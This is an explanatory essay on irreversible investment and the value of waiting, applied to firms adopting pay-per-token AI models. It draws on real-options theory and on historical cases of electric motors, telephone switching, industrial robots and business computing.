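# Irreversibility, option value and the pace of AI deployment in firms

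## Sunk costs, usage fees and the value of waiting

When a firm buys a machine, a factory or a computer system, it can seldom get all its money back if the purchase turns out badly. Economists call such spending irreversible investment. Since the 1970s they have shown that a firm with an uncertain payoff often does better to wait, even when the purchase already looks profitable, because it can learn more before spending the money. This is one reason firms may adopt a promising technology slowly.

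Artificial intelligence has changed how firms buy technology. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code. Other firms can use these models over the internet and are charged by the amount they use. A firm that tries a model and dislikes the results can stop using it and stop paying. How much this weakens the case for waiting depends on why waiting was worthwhile before.

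### Sunk and avoidable costs

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if it reverses its decision. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, gives product development, specialised factories and advertising as examples, because a firm cannot recover that money even if it closes down. An avoidable cost ends when the activity ends. Executives' salaries and auditors' fees are fixed costs, since they stay the same however much the firm produces, but they are avoidable because the firm can end them by shutting down.

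Accounts tend to blur the difference between sunk and recurring costs. A company that builds a factory may spread the cost over fifteen years, so a charge appears every year, much like a salary. Pindyck points out that the charge is different, because if the factory closes after five years, the company does not recover the remaining ten years' worth of the original cost.

A sunk cost should affect a decision only before the firm pays it. A firm deciding whether to build a factory should consider the price of building it. Once the factory is finished, the firm should ignore that price and compare what the factory will earn from then on with what it will cost to run.

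Irreversibility, the degree to which undoing a decision is costly or impossible, depends a good deal on resale. The cost of a billion-dollar steel mill is hard to recover by selling it to another steel company, because the owner will want to sell when steel prices have fallen, and by then the mill has lost its value to every other steel company. Trucks and office computers have buyers in all industries, but still sell for well below their purchase price when almost new. This is partly because buyers cannot judge the quality of a used machine and offer only an average price, so owners of good machines hold on to them. Investment in aircraft is much more reversible, since an airline can lease planes or resell them in an active market.

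### Why a profitable purchase may be worth postponing

Suppose a firm can pay 100 for a system that checks invoices. The system lasts forever and has no resale value. It is worth 11 to the firm in the first year. After that it is worth either 16 a year or 6 a year, with equal probability, and the firm learns which only when the first year is over. Each year's payoff arrives at the start of the year, and the interest rate is 10%.

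The usual way to judge the purchase is to add up the expected payoffs in today's money and subtract the cost. The average of 16 and 6 is 11, so the firm expects 11 now and 11 in every later year. The later payments are worth 110 today, because 110 in the bank at 10% would pay 11 a year forever. The system is therefore worth 121, and buying it now yields a gain of 21, so a firm using only this method would buy.

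If the firm instead waits a year, it loses the first payment of 11. If the news is good, it buys a system worth 176 (16 at once plus future payments worth 160) for 100, and gains 76. If the news is bad, the system is worth only 66 (6 plus 60), so the firm doesn't buy it. An even chance of gaining 76 is worth 38 next year, or 34.5 today.

| | If the news is good | If the news is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
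| Buy now | 71 | −29 | 21 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 69.1 | 0 | 34.5 |

*All figures are gains in today's money.*

So the firm should postpone a purchase that would, on average, make it money. The option to wait, meaning the ability to decide later with more information, is worth 34.5 here, and the firm gives it up when it buys. Pindyck treats this loss as a cost of buying like any other, which brings the system's full cost to 134.5, more than the 121 it is worth. The first year would have to bring in more than 24.5, instead of 11, for buying at once to be the better choice. Economists have a general formula for the adoption threshold, the value at which buying at once becomes better than waiting.

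Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, puts the same comparison in a handier form. A firm should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs the firm its first 11 but saves a year's interest on the 100, for a net cost of 1.91. The mistake would be paying 100 for something worth 66. That loss of 34 comes a year from now, so it amounts to 30.91 today, and multiplying it by the one-half chance of bad news gives 15.45. This is far more than 1.91, so the firm waits.

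Bernanke concluded from this rule that only the possible bad news matters to the decision to wait. If the good outcome in the example is 26 a year instead of 16, buying now is worth 71, more than three times as much as before. Waiting is worth 84.5, so its lead over buying is still 13.5. The better prospects raise the value of the system equally whether the firm buys now or later, but they do not reduce the loss it would suffer if the news were bad. The calculation uses plain averages, with no allowance for dislike of risk, and Bernanke's result holds even for an investor who enjoys a gamble.

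Under uncertainty, waiting is worthwhile only if the firm expects to learn something in the meantime. If a year's delay would bring no news, the firm would face the same gamble as before, and the gain of 21 would be worth only 19.1 today because it would come a year later. The firm should then buy at once. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis accordingly lists an opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Bernanke similarly distinguishes facts that an investor can learn by waiting from facts that will emerge only after the investment.

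### Where the idea came from

The argument for waiting began with land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, modeled a tract that society can develop now, develop later or preserve, and whose development nobody can undo. They concluded that in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefit and justifies some restriction of it. In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry showed that planners who compare projects by their expected returns as seen today will make irreversible decisions too early, which he named the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, later tested it on subjects who had to make one investment choice now and another later. Subjects who expected more information before the second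 choice took a less irreversible position in the first, which strongly supported Henry.

Bernanke's 1983 article applied this reasoning to firms and the business cycle. The earlier working paper used the example of an energy-importing country faced with a new cartel of energy exporters. Firms there can build energy-intensive or energy-saving equipment, and the right choice depends on whether the cartel lasts. Investment can collapse while they wait to find out, even though building something looks better than building nothing in every period.

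McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived an explicit formula for the value of the option to invest in a project whose own value drifts and fluctuates continuously. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In their 1982 working paper, they explained that waiting has value because the investment is irreversible, and that waiting would have no value if the investor could always recover the cost for certain.

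Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought this work together. The invoice example above is modelled on their widget factory, where the price of a widget goes up or down once and then stays fixed. They treat the opportunity to invest like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price, and the field has since been known as real options.

Although the environmental and financial strands look different, Fisher (1997) set out to show in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they are formally equivalent. The freedom to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting each have value only because of the other. The two strands can still give different numbers in a given case. In the invoice example, the news is worth 15.45 to a firm that has already decided not to buy this year, which is the value the environmental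 economists had in mind. An investor wants to know how much better waiting is than buying now, which is 13.5 after subtracting the 1.91 cost of delay.

### Paying by the token

A firm usually accesses a language model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The firm's software sends text to the supplier's computers, which run the model and send back its reply. The model stays on those computers, and the firm owns no part of it.

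Suppliers meter this traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and OpenAI puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The supplier charges one rate for the tokens the firm sends and a higher rate for the tokens the model returns. This is usage pricing, in which the firm pays for each unit it consumes instead of for equipment or a licence.

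According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a firm pays $8 for every million tokens it sends (the input) and $40 for every million the model returns (the output). The previous version cost $10 and $50. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists its most capable model at $10 per million input tokens. OpenAI's rate card for large business customers lists Astra's output at $50 per million tokens and the small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, a hundredth of Astra's prices.

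A firm that wants a 300-word summary of a 3,000-word contract sends a model about 4,000 tokens and receives about 400. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the input costs 3.2 cents and the output 1.6 cents, for a total of 4.8 cents. Summarizing 100,000 such contracts would cost $4,800, or $60 at Luna's prices. Actual bills are somewhat higher because the output can include reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer.

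The difference that matters for waiting is that a firm pays a machine's full price before the machine does any work, but pays for a model as it uses it. The firm that stops summarising contracts after the first thousand has spent about $48 and owes nothing more. Pindyck calculates what this freedom to stop is worth in a small example. A firm may enter a market for two periods, ignoring interest. It will earn 11.1 in the first period and then either nothing or 44.4, with equal chance. If it must pay a lump sum to enter, it can afford up to 33.3, its expected total earnings, or 16.7 per period. If it can instead pay a fee each period and quit when the market fails, it skips the second fee half the time, so it can afford up to 22.2 for each period it operates, a third more. Usage pricing gives a firm even more freedom, because a token bill also shrinks when the firm uses the model less, whereas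 Pindyck's fee is due in full for as long as the firm stays open.

Adoption still involves sunk costs. The firm has to connect the model to its own data, test it, train people and often rearrange their work, and it cannot recover that spending. How much of the old case for waiting remains depends on the size of these set-up costs relative to the price of the equipment they accompany.

In the invoice example, the firm gains 15.45 from the news only because it would otherwise have sunk the 100. If it no longer has to sink the 100, that reason to wait disappears, and so may a delay that would have protected other people. Arrow and Fisher wanted planners to wait because of damage to the environment. When McDonald and Siegel discuss a canal through the Everglades, the wetland park in Florida, they count the lost park among the costs. A private firm that built the canal would count the cost of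 digging, but would count the park only if someone made it pay. Caution about its own money might still have delayed the work for a year, and in that year people could have learned what the canal would do to the park. Firms that use AI can also cause external harm, meaning damage to other people that the firm does not pay for. Such a firm can end its token bill at any time, but that does not undo harm it has already caused.

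## When a firm should buy a technology it cannot resell

In the invoice example, the firm got all its new information at the end of the first year. Most firms learn gradually, and a technology's value to them rises and falls as customers, prices and competing products change. McDonald and Siegel's model, designed for this case, gives the adoption threshold for a firm that can buy at any time but can never undo the purchase.

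### Choosing when to buy

Let V be the value of the technology to the firm if it bought today, meaning today's value of everything the technology would earn from then on. The firm can buy at any time for a cost I, all of which is sunk. V changes continually:

dV = μV dt + σV dz

Here dV is the change in V over a very short time dt. The drift μ is the average growth rate of V, the volatility σ measures how widely V varies around that average, and dz is a random shock that averages zero. With no drift and a volatility of 20%, a technology worth 100 today has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between 80 and 120 in a year. The firm discounts future money at a rate r, which must be higher than μ. Otherwise V would grow at least as fast as the firm discounts it, and the firm would never have a reason to stop waiting.

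Suppose V and I are both 100, the drift is zero, the volatility is 20% and r is 4%. Buying now gains the firm nothing, but it could wait and buy when V first reaches some higher level. McDonald and Siegel find the best level by calculating what each possible one is worth. A dollar received when V first reaches a level C is worth (V/C)^β today, where β depends on the drift, the volatility and the discount rate, and is 2 in this example. The dollar is worth less when C is higher, because the firm will probably wait longer and V may never get there.

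A firm that plans to buy once the technology is worth 150 will gain 50 when it buys, and that gain is worth 50 × (100/150)², or 22.2, today. If it plans to buy at 200, it will gain 100, which is worth 25 today. If it waits for 300, it will gain 200, which is worth 22.2 today. The best plan is to buy at 200, twice what the technology costs.

The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Let F(V) be the value of the opportunity to buy. While the firm waits, the opportunity pays it nothing, so its whole return must come from expected growth in F, and that growth must match the interest on a sum of that size:

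½σ²V²F″(V) + μVF′(V) = rF(V)

F′ is the slope of F, and F″ is the rate at which the slope increases. The term with σ appears because F curves upward. A rise in V adds more to F than an equal fall takes away, so larger swings in V make the opportunity more valuable.

The equation has a solution of the form F(V) = AV^β, where A is a constant, as long as β satisfies

½σ²β(β−1) + μβ − r = 0

This quadratic has one negative root and one root above 1. The root above 1 is β, because the negative root would make the opportunity more valuable as the technology's value fell toward zero.

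Two conditions then determine the threshold V*. Value matching requires that, at the threshold, the opportunity is worth what the firm gains by buying: F(V*) = V* − I. Smooth pasting requires that the value of the opportunity and the gain from buying have the same slope there, so that an extra dollar of V adds a dollar to each: F′(V*) = 1.

Value matching alone cannot determine the threshold. Maoz (2004) points out in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* that it holds for any level at which a firm might decide to buy, including bad ones. Smooth pasting rules out the bad ones because the slopes agree only at 200. If the firm plans to buy at 300, the opportunity is worth 186.9 when V is 290, but buying then would gain 190, so the firm has waited too long. If it plans to buy at 150, it gains 50 when V gets there, but waiting for 200 would be worth 56.3 at that point, so the firm has bought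 too early.

Putting F(V) = AV^β into the two conditions gives AV*^β = V* − I and βAV*^β = V*. Together they mean that β(V* − I) = V*, and so

V* = I × β/(β−1)

With μ = 0 and r = 4%, a volatility of 20% makes β equal to 2, and the firm waits until V is twice I. At a volatility of 40%, β falls to about 1.37 and the firm waits until V is about 3.7 times I. Without volatility, the firm would buy as soon as V covered the cost, so volatility accounts for all of the option premium here, which is the gap between the threshold and the cost.

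Drift also matters because it changes how much a firm loses by waiting. If V is growing, most of the value will still be there later. With a volatility of 20% and V growing by 2% a year, the threshold rises to 3.4 times the cost. If V is shrinking by 5% a year, the threshold drops to 1.33 times the cost, because the opportunity loses value while the firm waits.

### Why only bad news counts

The threshold rises with volatility, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Maoz shows that this is consistent with Bernanke's point that only possible bad news makes waiting worthwhile, by comparing a firm that buys now with one that waits until profits next rise above today's level. Once profits reach that higher level, both firms own the technology and earn the same, so the good news does not affect the comparison. The only difference is that, until then, the first firm collects profits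 and the second puts off paying I, permanently if profits never reach that level.

Maoz concludes from this comparison that the firm should buy if the technology would cover its cost even if its profits could never rise above today's level. At a discount rate of 4%, a technology worth 200 earns 8 a year. If its profits could fall below 8 and recover, but never go higher, the technology would be worth 100 at a volatility of 20%, which is what it costs. The upside that the firm has to ignore makes up half of the technology's value, so the firm needs V to be twice I. At a volatility of 40%, the upside makes up nearly three-quarters of the value.

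A limit on very high profits therefore does not change when a firm should buy. If a regulator capped the profits in this example at 12 a year, the technology would be worth less, but the firm should still buy when profits reach 8. Maoz suggests that the same holds for taxes that fall only on high returns.

Bernanke also pointed out that a firm may be right to buy a technology with a small expected gain at once and put off buying another with a much larger expected gain. In the model, a firm should immediately buy a technology that costs 100 and is worth 105 if that value is constant, but it should wait to buy one that costs the same and is worth 350 if the volatility of its value is 40%.

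### A higher threshold need not mean later adoption

Uncertainty does not always delay adoption, as Sarkar (2000) showed in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*. Economists had for a while generally accepted that it did. Volatility raises the threshold V must reach before the firm buys, but it also makes V move further and faster. A volatile V may therefore be more likely to reach a high threshold within a given time than a steadier V is to reach a low one.

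*Comments on the investment-uncertainty relationship in a real option model* (Cappuccio and Moretto, 2001) gives the formula for the chance that V reaches its threshold within a given number of years. The table applies it to a technology that costs 100, with no drift and a discount rate of 4%.

| Volatility | Adoption threshold | Chance of adoption within 10 years if V is 100 today | Chance of adoption within 10 years if V is 50 today | Chance of ever adopting if V is 50 today |
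|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 142 | 22% | 0.06% | 35% |
| 20% | 200 | 19% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 40% | 373 | 14% | 3.6% | 13% |

If the technology is already worth its cost, more volatility makes adoption within ten years less likely. If it is worth only half its cost, more volatility makes adoption within ten years much more likely, because a steady value would almost never double or triple in that time. Even in this case, more volatility lowers the chance that the firm ever adopts. Cappuccio and Moretto prove that this is always true unless the technology's value grows fast enough that it is certain to reach the threshold eventually.

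Sarkar's own example instead relies on investors demanding a higher return from a more volatile project, so the cost of waiting rises with volatility. Cappuccio and Moretto reproduced Sarkar's curve and then held the cost of waiting fixed. For a project initially worth exactly its cost, with five years to decide, the chance of investing then fell steadily as volatility rose, except where the project's value was growing after an allowance for risk. Lund (2005), in *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?*, also objected that investors demand extra return only for the part of a project's risk that moves with the wider market, and that part need not grow when the project becomes more volatile.

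Lukas and Welling (2014), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship*, note that in Sarkar's example uncertainty still raises both the threshold and the average wait, and only the chance of investing by a given date behaves unexpectedly. They also describe later work in which the threshold itself falls. If a project has a limited life and investors demand a higher return as uncertainty grows, a small increase from a low level of uncertainty makes the firm buy sooner. A firm that expects to replace an AI system within a few years meets the limited-life condition, so uncertainty may not be a reason for it to wait.

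### Do uncertain firms invest more cautiously?

Nobody can observe a firm's threshold directly. In *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (2006), Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen tested one of its implications, that a firm facing more uncertainty should increase its investment by less when sales rise. They followed 672 listed British manufacturers between 1972 and 1991 and measured each firm's uncertainty each year by how much its share price moved from day to day.

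A firm at the lower quartile of uncertainty responded to a given rise in sales about twice as strongly in the first year as a firm at the upper quartile. A firm at the 10th percentile responded four times as strongly as one at the 90th. After the first OPEC oil crisis, average uncertainty among these firms rose by about as much as the difference between the lower and upper quartiles. The gap in response between low- and high-uncertainty firms closed slowly, and some of it remained after ten years. Bloom and colleagues' estimate was too imprecise to show whether uncertainty changes how much capital a firm holds in the long run.

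To connect this caution with irreversibility, Bloom and colleagues simulated firms that lose half the price when they resell specialised equipment and a fifth when they resell vehicles. The simulated firms were cautious to a similar degree. But when the researchers replaced the resale losses with a fixed cost of disruption, such as output lost while a factory closes for a refit, uncertainty made firms respond more strongly to rising sales. Fewer parts of the firm invested, but those that did made bigger purchases. The original result may therefore not apply to AI, since a firm that rents a model has nothing to resell but may still have to interrupt its work to install it.

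Bloom and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that firms used to uncertainty pay less attention to recent sales when they predict future ones. The theory predicts a stronger effect for firms with more market power, but the researchers did not find one, perhaps because their measures of market power were crude.

Handley and Li (2020), in *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*, measured uncertainty differently, by counting how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appeared in about a million annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission between 1994 and 2016. They linked the counts to company accounts and confidential census records on individual plants.

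Manufacturing plants added an average of about 0.8% a year to their buildings and equipment. When the parent company's use of these words was one standard deviation above average, that growth was about half a percentage point lower than if the company had not used them at all. The plants' response to a rise in sales was also about half as strong. Handley and Li checked in two ways whether companies were using "uncertainty" as a polite word for bad results. First, they compared plants belonging to the same company in the same year, which removes the effect of anything going badly for the company as a whole. The weaker response to sales remained. Second, they looked at closures, because companies in trouble would be expected to shut plants. The uncertain companies did not close more plants, and they opened, bought and sold fewer. Firms would behave this way if they were waiting for news before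 expanding or shrinking.

Uncertainty clearly reduced spending on equipment, but its effect on the level of spending on buildings could not be distinguished from zero, even though building purchases are usually harder to reverse. Handley and Li suggest that a firm can easily postpone replacing a machine, whereas repairs to a plant depend more on the long-run outlook. They also added share-price volatility, a measure close to the one Bloom and colleagues used. Higher volatility was associated with lower investment, but it did not weaken the response of investment to sales.

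Two studies using different measures, countries and periods both found that high uncertainty roughly halves firms' investment response to rising sales. This is good evidence that uncertain firms hold back, but weaker evidence that irreversibility is the reason. Neither study compares machines a firm owns with machines it rents, the comparison that matters most for AI.

### Where the model fits AI badly

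The formula describes a single purchase that a firm makes in full or not at all. Companies seldom invest this way. Bloom and colleagues found that almost every large firm invested something in a given year. A firm can also buy AI in small amounts, for one team or one task at a time. Bernanke's paper covers purchases of any size and compares the investor's knowledge to an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success. Each new observation adds a marble. If the urn holds two of each colour, one more black marble lowers the estimate from 50% to 40%. If it holds fifty of each, the estimate hardly changes. The investor should therefore commit less while the urn holds few marbles and invest more as it fills.

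In Bernanke's model, new information arrives whether or not the investor has bought anything. But a firm learns much of what it needs to know about AI only by trying it on some of the firm's own work, which weakens the case for staying out altogether.

The formula also covers only one decision-maker. Lukas and Welling examine a project in which one party offers a second party a share of the value and the second party chooses when to start, as might happen when a supplier and a customer both put money into a system. Suppose the project costs 100, β is 2, and the second party must pay half the cost. The first party's best offer is then a third of the value. The second party waits until its share is worth twice its own cost of 50, which happens when V is 300. Their combined gain would be larger if they started when V was 200.

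In McDonald and Siegel's basic case, a firm has a patent or a trade secret, so it can wait as long as it likes without losing its opportunity. A firm that wants to use a language model has no such protection, because its rivals can rent the same one. McDonald and Siegel also consider an innovator whose opportunity can vanish suddenly when somebody else brings out a better product. They find that this risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the technology in the main example had a 10% chance each year of becoming worthless, the threshold would drop from 200 to about 146.

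Finally, a firm in this model pays I once and can never give up the technology. The option premium compensates it for the risk of being stuck with the technology when the news is bad. Models that let a firm abandon the technology add a second, lower threshold at which it does so. Those models more closely describe a firm that pays for AI by the token.

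## What was sunk in earlier automation

Usage pricing spares a firm the sunk cost of equipment, but not the sunk cost of reorganising around it. It should speed up adoption a great deal if the cost of equipment was the main thing that delayed earlier automation, but only a little if most of the delay came from having to change buildings, software, jobs and customers' habits. Electric motors, automatic telephone exchanges, industrial robots and networked business computers give some evidence on the causes of delay.

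A large cost can delay adoption even without uncertainty, which raises the adoption threshold. A firm too small to earn back a fixed cost will not pay it, even if it is certain about future returns. In all four cases, the evidence is better at showing which cost was large than whether firms were waiting for more information.

### Electric motors in old factories

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them.

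Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electric power spread through American manufacturing. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

The first motors replaced the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, engineers put them in the basement beside the old engines and belted them to the existing shafts, so that one motor drove 1,200 looms. Some later factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Putting a motor on every machine did not become usual until the 1920s.

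Cheaper power was a weak reason to change, because energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's output, and the whole cost of driving the machinery was probably about 5%. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and enlarge a department without stopping production. Manufacturers who had done this often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The typical gain may have been smaller, because they made these reports at engineering meetings, where enthusiasts were probably over-represented.

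Even so, the gain from electricity took decades to show. The economic historian Paul David made this point in a 1990 paper comparing the electric dynamo with the computer. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, an observer in 1900, about twenty years after the first generating stations opened, would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

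Factories could also buy their power instead of generating it, much as firms can now rent AI from suppliers. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919 they were buying the electricity for 57% of it from utilities. Devine's figures imply that purchased power accounted for about two-thirds of the motor capacity that factories added over that decade. Some utilities also paid for part of the change. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free.

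Renting power from utilities made the most difference to firms that had no power plant to replace. Many small firms could not afford one, and utilities made electricity available to them for the first time. Utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment early.

This reluctance was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a steam engine costs 60 a year to run, and a new one costs 400 to buy, or 40 a year in interest at 10%. A utility offers the same power for 80 a year. A firm building a factory buys the power, because a new engine would cost 100 a year in total. A firm with a working engine keeps it, because the 400 is already sunk and running the engine costs only 60. Renting the new technology cannot remove this kind of delay, because the delay comes from the sunk cost of the old one.

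A firm with a new site could design the plant around purchased power and individual motors. Productivity figures fit the view that this redesign mattered more than the motors themselves. Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards, as individual motors became common. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, rose by half in the 1920s. Some of that rise came from buying power, which moved the cost of generators from the factories' accounts to the utilities'.

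Immature technology also explains part of the delay. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than the older type, but users could not vary their speed without harming performance. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors, and Devine concludes that tools designed for individual motors were probably not in wide use until after the First World War. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric was still recommending shared motors for many factories. A manufacturer in 1910 therefore had good reason to be unsure which arrangement would prevail, though Devine's evidence cannot show how many delayed for that reason.

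### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and AT&T replaced its last local operators in 1978.

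Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. The price of equipment should have been less of an obstacle for AT&T than for almost any other firm. It had ready access to capital, and a subsidiary made its switches, so no outside supplier could exploit it. Regulators set its prices to give it a certain return on its capital, so it could more easily justify higher prices after buying expensive machinery. It also stood to save a great deal, since its engineers expected automatic switching to cut the number of operators it needed by 70% to 80%.

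Telephone operators were difficult to replace because almost everything else in the business depended on them. They timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers who did not know a number, and handled emergencies. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters on the telephone dial. The company also had to rewire exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, issue new handsets and directories, and use newspapers, radio and films to teach the public to dial.

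Feigenbaum and Gross explain the effect of these connections with a model, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose a firm has ten activities, such as billing and repairs, and each combines a task of its own with one shared task, connecting calls. An activity costs 0.85 when both tasks are done by hand. Automating a task saves 0.10, but doing the two tasks by different methods adds 0.15. If the firm automates only the connecting of calls, the cost of each activity rises to 0.90. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for eleven changes instead of one. The firm should therefore wait until it can afford to automate everything, and the switching equipment will then be a small part of its sunk cost.

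Census records support the idea that the whole business had to change. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the local exchange switched to dialling, while the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose. These job counts show that a reorganisation took place, but not what it cost.

Reorganisation explains only part of the ninety years. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s failed because the machines brought no real savings and did not improve service, and the machines took more than another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. AT&T then developed a standard procedure that it could repeat in each town, but it still needed almost sixty years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this second delay mainly to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers,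 so a city with 40,000 subscribers has 400 times as many as a town with 2,000. Manual switching was therefore far more expensive to run in cities, and replacing it saved far more there. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

The fixed cost of an automatic exchange probably did delay adoption in these small towns, and it would have mattered less if they could have paid for switching by the call. This is the best evidence in the four cases that renting equipment could speed up adoption.

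Two other explanations have weaker support. Cities where more young women had jobs, a sign of a tight labour market, did not switch earlier, even though AT&T complained that it could not find enough suitable operators. Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal services ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one. Their slowness makes it less likely that monopoly and American regulation explain AT&T's.

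### The robot and the rest of the bill

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, sort or assemble. Their use grew slowly at first. Acemoglu (2025) reports that the Netherlands had 12 robots for every 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 68 in 2014 and 209 in 2020.

Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimates what adoption cost individual firms. Almost all of Denmark's robots are imported, so customs records show which firms bought them, when, and for how much. Humlum linked these records to data on the firms' sales and staff from 1995 to 2015. Adopters spent an average of about $600,000 on robots. By an industry rule of thumb, the machinery is about a third of the cost of a working system, and installation and integration make up the rest. That puts the full cost at about $1.8 million, or 13% of an average adopter's annual sales.

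Humlum also inferred the sunk cost from how slowly firms adopted robots. Sales rose by about 20% at firms that adopted them, relative to similar firms that did not. Yet only 31% of Danish manufacturers had robots almost thirty years after the technology arrived. Humlum built a model in which each firm weighs the extra profit against a sunk cost, and estimated how large that cost must be to explain such slow adoption. For firms that did adopt, it was about 25% of a year's sales in 2015, nearly twice the bill.

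| Part of the cost | Share of a year's sales |
|---|---|
| Robot machinery | about 4% |
| Installation and integration | about 9% |
| Remaining cost needed to explain slow adoption | about 12% |

*The split follows from Humlum's estimates and the industry rule of thumb.*

The robot itself made up about a sixth of the estimated cost of adopting it. Humlum also found that the part of the cost common to all firms fell more slowly than the price of robots, which again suggests that something other than the machinery held firms back.

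The last row of the table covers everything else that kept firms from buying robots. That includes disruption and reorganisation, but it may also include doubt about whether robots would work. Humlum's model assumes that firms know how robots will affect their productivity. If firms were unsure and delayed for that reason, the model would count their option premium as a cost.

Firms also bought robots in bursts. About 70% of adopters bought in only one year, and on average the biggest year accounted for 90% of a firm's spending on robots. Fixed costs of reorganisation would produce this pattern, since a firm that has to stop and redesign a production line has good reason to buy all its robots at the same time. Bloom and colleagues' simulated firms, described earlier, behaved similarly when they faced a fixed cost of disruption.

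The benefits also took time to appear. Humlum followed firms for four years after adoption and found that their sales and staffing adjusted gradually, probably because they made further investments after the robots arrived. Rodrigo (2021) similarly attributes the delay in productivity gains from robots to the time firms need to reorganise their production lines.

Labour costs and skills offer a partly separate explanation. Pozzoli found that Danish firms imported fewer robots in municipalities with a larger share of migrants, which fits a model where low-skilled workers and robots can replace each other. Where such workers are plentiful, a firm has less to gain from a robot, whatever the robot costs to install. Skilled workers, by contrast, make adoption easier. Humlum found that adopters' spending on engineers, researchers and skilled technicians rose by about 30%, so a firm that could not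 hire them would have struggled to use robots.

### Cheap computers and expensive change

Business computing is a clear case in which falling equipment prices did not bring quick change. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the price of computer investment in the United States fell by more than 17% a year between 1975 and 1996. At that rate, a computer would have cost about a fiftieth as much in 1996 as in 1975.

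Large organisations in the 1980s ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, big central computers that did most of the work. By the end of the decade they had an alternative, client/server computing, in which personal computers on desks shared the work with smaller central machines. Technologists expected a quick switch. Mainframe sales weakened, but mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing in the early 1990s, at a slower rate.

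Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 American computing centres that had used mainframes in 1989, roughly 60% of all such users, until 1994. They tested several explanations for why some switched later than others against the software that each centre was running in 1989. They rejected the explanation that suppliers such as IBM had locked customers in, which predicted that centres relying on their mainframe supplier's own software would switch last. They also rejected the explanation that computing departments were protecting their jobs, which predicted that centres with powerful departments would be slowest.

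The evidence instead supported an explanation based on what they call co-invention, the work that users do to make a technology useful in their own organisation. Centres with complex or unusual systems faced the highest switching costs, because they had to redesign programs, jobs and sometimes their dealings with customers, and no supplier could sell them a ready-made solution. Technologists had expected these centres to switch first, because they were the most dissatisfied with their mainframes.

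Scientific calculation, such as weather simulation, began to leave mainframes in the 1970s and 1980s. It involved few people, and junior scientists often managed the computers themselves. Bank cash machines and airline reservations also relied on mainframes, but they were much harder to move because staff and customers used them constantly.

Hardware historically took only a fifth to a quarter of the budget of a typical central computing facility, so cheaper hardware alone could change only a small part of the total. The rest of the budget overstates how much firms sank in reorganising around the machine, because much of it paid for daily operation, a cost a firm can avoid by shutting the system down.

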